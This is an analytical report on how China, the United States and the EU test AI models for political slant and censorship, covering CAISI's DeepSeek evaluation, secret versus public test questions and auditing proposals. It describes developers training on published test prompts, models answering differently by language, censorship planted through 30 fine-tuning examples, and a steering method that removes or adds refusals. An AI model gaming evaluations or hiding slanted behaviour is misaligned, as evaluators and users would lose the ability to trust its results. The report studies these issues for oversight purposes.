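However, a few censored answers can be enough to pass censorship on to another model. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, as well as some on other Chinese subjects. Its mathematics and science scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have had no reason to suspect censorship. Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a Llama model on answers from DeepSeek's hosted service and could detect a difference after one pass through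 the data.

Developers can also reduce the censorship. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a change to a Qwen3 model's internal activity that cut its refusals of political questions from 92% to 24%. The change largely preserved the model's other abilities and its refusals of dangerous requests. The same method can add refusals on a chosen subject. A model that stops refusing may still give the official account, because the method doesn't replace what the model learned in training.

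Foreign buyers should therefore test the exact model version and provider they plan to use. They should also read some of the answers in full, since a model that never refuses a question can still repeat official phrases.

### Has the American order changed anything?

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of Executive Order 14319. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed tests of political bias in the months after President Trump signed it, which is the best evidence that developers responded. Each company reported good results for its own models.

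The order may have encouraged the companies to publish these results, but it can hardly explain all of the improvement that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. OpenAI released that model in August 2025, about two weeks after the order, and must have done most of the training before then. Anthropic's results show no sign of a change either, since the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5, but both scores were so high that a small improvement would be hard to see.

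xAI had moved many of Grok's answers to the right by 11 July 2025, and Trump signed the order later that month. Someone who compared Grok's answers from spring and autumn might wrongly have credited the order with a change that Musk had wanted anyway.

Independent tests don't show whether models' political slant has grown or shrunk, because nobody has run the same test, with the same questions and graders, on models from before and after July 2025. OpenAI's models still came last in two tests from 2026, one by Stray and colleagues and one by the Washington Post, so the order has not obviously made them neutral.

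It is also unclear when an effect should have begun. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures, and even then a vendor could meet the minimum requirements without changing its model.

A convincing study would compare companies that sell to the government with companies that don't, and look for a larger change on the subjects the order names, such as systemic racism, than on other disputed subjects. It could also compare a developer's government version with its public one to learn whether the order affects only what federal employees see, as the administration assumes in its legal argument, or what everyone sees, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fears.

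### Elections and chatbots in the EU

The Digital Services Act has had even less time to affect ChatGPT. OpenAI has not yet had to report how ChatGPT handles questions about elections, and X has left Grok out of its risk reports. Neither chatbot therefore has an official assessment to compare with the answers voters get.

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Google restricted the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer. It did the same in other parts of the world, so European law can't be the only reason.

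Outside tests give little reason to think the problem is solved. Chatbots did badly on the Danish candidate tests and in Forum AI's study of the American midterms. But neither study compared answers before and after a company added a safeguard, so they can't show whether safeguards help.

Such a comparison would have to measure more than the number of errors. A chatbot that sent every voter to the electoral authority's website would never give a wrong polling date, but it wouldn't explain how two parties differ on pensions. Researchers could ask about the same election in several EU languages before and after OpenAI's duties begin, and record errors, refusals and links to official sources separately. They would need to collect the first set of answers before January 2027.

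## Who writes the test, and who can check it?

A developer whose model fails a political test would want to see the questions the model got wrong, find out who marked the answers, and appeal the result. How much of this the developer can do depends on the government.

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | Providers write question banks to a national standard, and officials write questions of their own | Usually the vendor, though an agency may use its own test under GSA's clause | The auditor, starting from benchmarks the company supplies |
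| Who runs it | The provider, then the Cyberspace Administration | Usually the vendor, sometimes the agency | An auditor that the company hires |
| Are the questions public? | No | No duty to publish | Not necessarily |
| Are the results public? | No | No duty to publish | Yes, without confidential parts |
| Pass mark | 90% safe answers on the provider's test, unknown on the officials' test | None for neutrality | None, the auditor gives an opinion |
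| Penalty | No public release, or suspension later | Suspension or loss of the contract, sometimes with costs | None from the audit itself, but the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of global revenue |
| Appeal | None in the Interim Measures | Contract dispute procedures and the courts | The company can reject recommendations with reasons and challenge a fine in the EU courts |

The Chinese state has published the political line it enforces, but outsiders can't see how officials interpret it. For example, a provider knows from the standard that its model must not damage social stability, but it may have to fail the test to learn whether a gloomy answer about youth unemployment does that.

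The text of the American rule favours neither party, so any political bias would have to come from the test. Suppose an agency tests models with a secret set of 100 paired requests, 60 about race and gender and two about presidential power. Even if every pair were perfectly balanced, a model that always defended a president's right to ignore the courts would lose at most two points, and someone who read only the contract would not notice the uneven weighting.

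Officials can also vary the rule from one purchase to the next. The Pentagon's October memorandum makes compliance mandatory but lets each part of the military adapt the template language to the context and risk of a purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lets agencies use vendors' disclosures more broadly in comparing bids, if the solicitation includes relevant criteria. An official could therefore mark a bid down for the model's political slant without accusing the vendor of breaking any rule. The vendor could protest the award but would have no alleged violation to disprove.

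Of the three, only the European audits have published results. The most political decisions are made outside the audit and involve no test questions. Before the audit, a company chooses which risks to elections to list, and afterwards the Commission chooses which companies to investigate.

### Secret questions and public ones

If a tester publishes 50 questions on immigration, a developer can train a model to answer those 50 well without changing its other answers on immigration. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then outsiders cannot check whether a question is loaded or whether the tester marked a good answer as biased.

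Outsiders can examine public tests in a way they cannot examine the questions that Chinese officials put to models. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) examined CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark made of real exam questions from the internet. Much of it covers subjects such as literature and traffic rules, but a section called "security study" has questions about China's military and American military strategy.

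There is also evidence that results on a developer's preferred questions can mislead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 did about as well as leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but worse on some that DeepSeek had left out, including one with held-back questions. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance so that the results couldn't influence the choice. The benchmarks did not concern politics, and DeepSeek may have reported its best results without having trained the model for those benchmarks.

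An agency can get some of the benefits of both approaches by publishing its method and withholding some of the questions. Stray and colleagues took the issues and survey questions for their neutrality benchmark from established opinion polls, adapted Reddit posts into prompts, and released the full list of issues and questions. An agency could use the same method with newer posts and keep the prompts secret, and vendors would still know how it chose them.

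Splitting the prompts at random would let each side check the other. Suppose an agency publishes 500 prompts and hides 500, and graders find a slant in 2% of a model's answers to the published set and 8% of its answers to the hidden one. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{500} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{500}} \approx 0.014$$

The gap of six percentage points is more than four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation and the developer has probably trained on the published prompts. The vendor can also infer what the agency tests for. If 300 of the published prompts concern race and gender, roughly 300 of the hidden ones probably do too. That inference fails if the agency chooses which prompts to publish, so someone outside the agency should divide the prompts into published and hidden sets.

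A tester can also release questions after using them, as examination boards do with past papers. The vendor could then contest a bad question, though only after it had counted against the model. GSA offered something similar in its June draft for when the government acted against a contractor over bias. But the tester would need a constant supply of new questions, and there may be only a few dozen current political disputes to ask about.

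If the questions have to stay secret, the tester can show them to a reviewer it doesn't control, such as a judge who can read confidential evidence. The tester could publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test, so the reviewer could confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the answers. The reviewer would also need the power to order a new test. An agency's own complaints office would be a weak substitute, because the official who ordered the test could overrule it.

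### The American test of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that included a test of whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's line. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

American officials had already been running such tests privately. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story from July 2025, reports that State and Commerce Department staff gave Chinese models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They scored whether a model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's position. One official said the results might be published to warn people about slanted Chinese tools.

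CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to politics. Some were private benchmarks it had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. For the political test, it checked each answer against a set of Party talking points. CAISI explained in a later evaluation that a model's score is the average percentage of talking points it aligns with. The announcement of the DeepSeek results omits the number of questions, the names of the agencies that helped write them, and whether people or another model judged the answers.

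Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese on CAISI's test for Party narratives, while the American models scored 2–3%. CAISI ran the models' weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain the difference. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models had echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as the American ones. A reader who saw only that ratio might not realize that V3.1 scored just 12% even in Chinese.

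By December 2025, CAISI had added questions and talking points to the test. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warned that, because of the additions, these scores were not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Without the warning, someone could easily have read the rise from 12% to 26% as a sharp increase in censorship.

CAISI presents the score as a measure of censorship, but it may miss refusals, the most obvious kind. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests aligns with no talking points, so it would presumably score zero, the same as a model that describes the killings in full. The earlier State and Commerce tests scored engagement separately, which avoids this problem.

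Other testers reported much higher figures. Taipei Times (2025) reported that a US House committee found DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses to suit the Party. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked five Chinese chatbots about false claims promoted by Beijing. They failed to give accurate information 60% of the time, according to *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025). These results don't contradict CAISI's, because each tester counted something different. NewsGuard counted "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim, while a model would probably have to call the matter disputed to pass an American neutrality test.

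The tester's concerns also affect which questions it asks. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* reports that DeepSeek was fairly neutral about Estonia's return to independence in 1991 but more evasive about recent events. DeepSeek often declined to discuss a Chinese ambassador's remark in 2023 that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law. An American tester would be much less likely to think of asking about that remark.

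One supporter quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) said that CAISI had confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models. Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, called the evaluation "a political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. The article objected that nobody could reproduce results from private benchmarks and that CAISI hadn't tested American models for American bias. It also argued that a model that reflects Chinese perspectives because it learned from Chinese data is not a security vulnerability. Hartford's complaint that CAISI left out other open models is only partly right, because the evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has public weights.

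The complaint about reproducibility is sound, and CAISI was not a disinterested tester. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Still, CAISI is probably right about the direction of the slant, since Pan and Xu, Naseh and colleagues, and others found much the same tendency with different questions. The secrecy is a bigger problem for judging how large the slant is.

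### Could CAISI test American models this way?

CAISI has already run its test on American models, but the test covered only the Chinese government's claims. To test for an American political line, CAISI would need new lists of talking points, perhaps the White House's claims about tariffs and the Democratic Party's claims about voter identification laws, and someone would have to decide which of those claims were misleading. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff would find it much easier to call claims misleading when they came from the president's opponents than when they came from the president.

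The federal neutrality rules wouldn't prevent this. OMB's memorandum doesn't apply when agencies develop tests for general use, so the Unbiased AI Principles don't bind the people who write those tests.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum's method compares models with one another, so it needs no answer key and works for American subjects as well as Chinese ones. But they acknowledge that comparing against Eastern models could give different results. If every American model had the same slant, the method would treat that slant as normal.

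Officials can also influence the public record by choosing which models to test for political narratives. CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has sections on general capabilities, hacking, the security of AI agents and safeguards, but none on political narratives. The reason may be ordinary, such as a lack of time. But an agency could also leave out such a section to protect a favoured company, and critics would have no slanted question to object to.

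In China, the Fudan University laboratory likewise tested an American model, GPT-4o, against the official line and gave it a low score on core socialist values. Testers in each country have found the other country's models politically unsound, as one would expect when each side writes its own criteria.

### When requirements conflict

If a company trains its model to call Taiwan a province of China so that it can offer the model in Shanghai, an American agency could object to that answer and ask what the company changed.

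GSA's June draft gave contractors 30 days after winning a contract to certify whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. A reseller might not know. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that developers typically don't share this information with their customers.

Undoing the change may be harder than disclosing it. Colville and colleagues consistently found in their tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance. A company might therefore prefer to keep separate versions, or a single model that behaves differently in each language. Kimi K2 Thinking's scores would fit the second approach, since the model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. Censored Chinese training text could also produce this pattern unintentionally. Either way, someone who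 used the model in Chinese would get the more heavily censored answers, even in San Francisco.

A change made for European regulators could also hurt a company's bid for an American federal contract. If OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from predicting election results to reduce its risks under the Digital Services Act, an American agency could ask about the change, and an official who considers the Act censorship might hold it against the bid. Conversely, a model trained to give both sides of every dispute might present a false claim about voting procedures as one side of an argument. An American grader might reward the balance, while a European auditor would ask whether the company had assessed the risk to voters.

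Conflicts can arise inside the United States too. On 11 December 2025, the day OMB issued its memorandum, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify such laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". The Federal Trade Commission had the same deadline to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such requirements. The order cited as an example a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes for protected groups.

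The legal theory is that a company deceives its customers if it replaces a true answer with a false one to satisfy a state. This makes sense for statements of fact but is much less convincing for a score that predicts a job applicant's performance, because correcting a biased score can make it more accurate. The theory could also embarrass the administration, because a federal neutrality term that led a vendor to describe settled science as disputed would also alter a truthful output. The order, however, is aimed only at the states.

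The order can't repeal a state law, and neither can a Commerce Department list or a Federal Trade Commission policy statement. A state can keep enforcing its law until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Vendors therefore still have to comply, and a federal agency can ask what they changed to do so.

### Proposals for fairer tests

Stray and colleagues' definition of neutrality implies that people on opposing sides of an issue should judge the answers. They also asked their participants about bias and fairness, to see whether these questions measured something different from approval. Their method would make it harder for one party to set the correct answers, but it might stop working if it were used to award contracts. The study's participants had nothing to gain from the outcome, but graders chosen by the parties could fail every answer that didn't favour their side if they knew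 that a large contract depended on their marks. Voters chosen at random would have less reason to do so, though they might miss factual errors.

Another idea is to have several auditors compete. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy oversight from one of them. They were writing about safety, but the same arrangement could stop a single agency from controlling every political test. Developers might hire the most lenient auditor, however. A government could prevent this by assigning auditors at random, but it could still refuse a licence to an auditor whose politics it disliked. The range of results for DeepSeek also suggests that competing audits would confuse buyers unless each auditor published what it had counted.

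Fisher and colleagues' "political nutrition label" would replace the pass mark with disclosure and let buyers decide which leanings they could accept. This suits a government that doesn't want to define neutrality, and it resembles the executive order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. But the label's accuracy would depend on how honest the developer is and how well it understands its own system. A label based on xAI's published prompts for Grok would have missed a line that the company blamed for the July 2025 incident. Someone would still have to test the model to check the label, and whoever designed the label would have to choose which leanings to measure.

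Vendors have mostly asked for clearer standards and better protection when officials find fault. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted GSA to replace "neutral, nonpartisan" with testable criteria or an established evaluation framework. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that contractors and "the relatively educated public" should be able to understand the requirements. An appeal is of little use without such a standard, because the judge would have nothing to compare the official's decision with. Contractors also need a clear standard to meet their reporting duties. The final clause requires them to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

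The Coalition also proposed that a contractor should be liable only if its own configuration, action or omission had caused the problem. That would be fair to a small company that connects an agency to someone else's model. But if the slant came from the original training, the contractor could blame the developer, which might have no contract with the government. The agency could then stop using the model, but it could not make either company pay to replace it.
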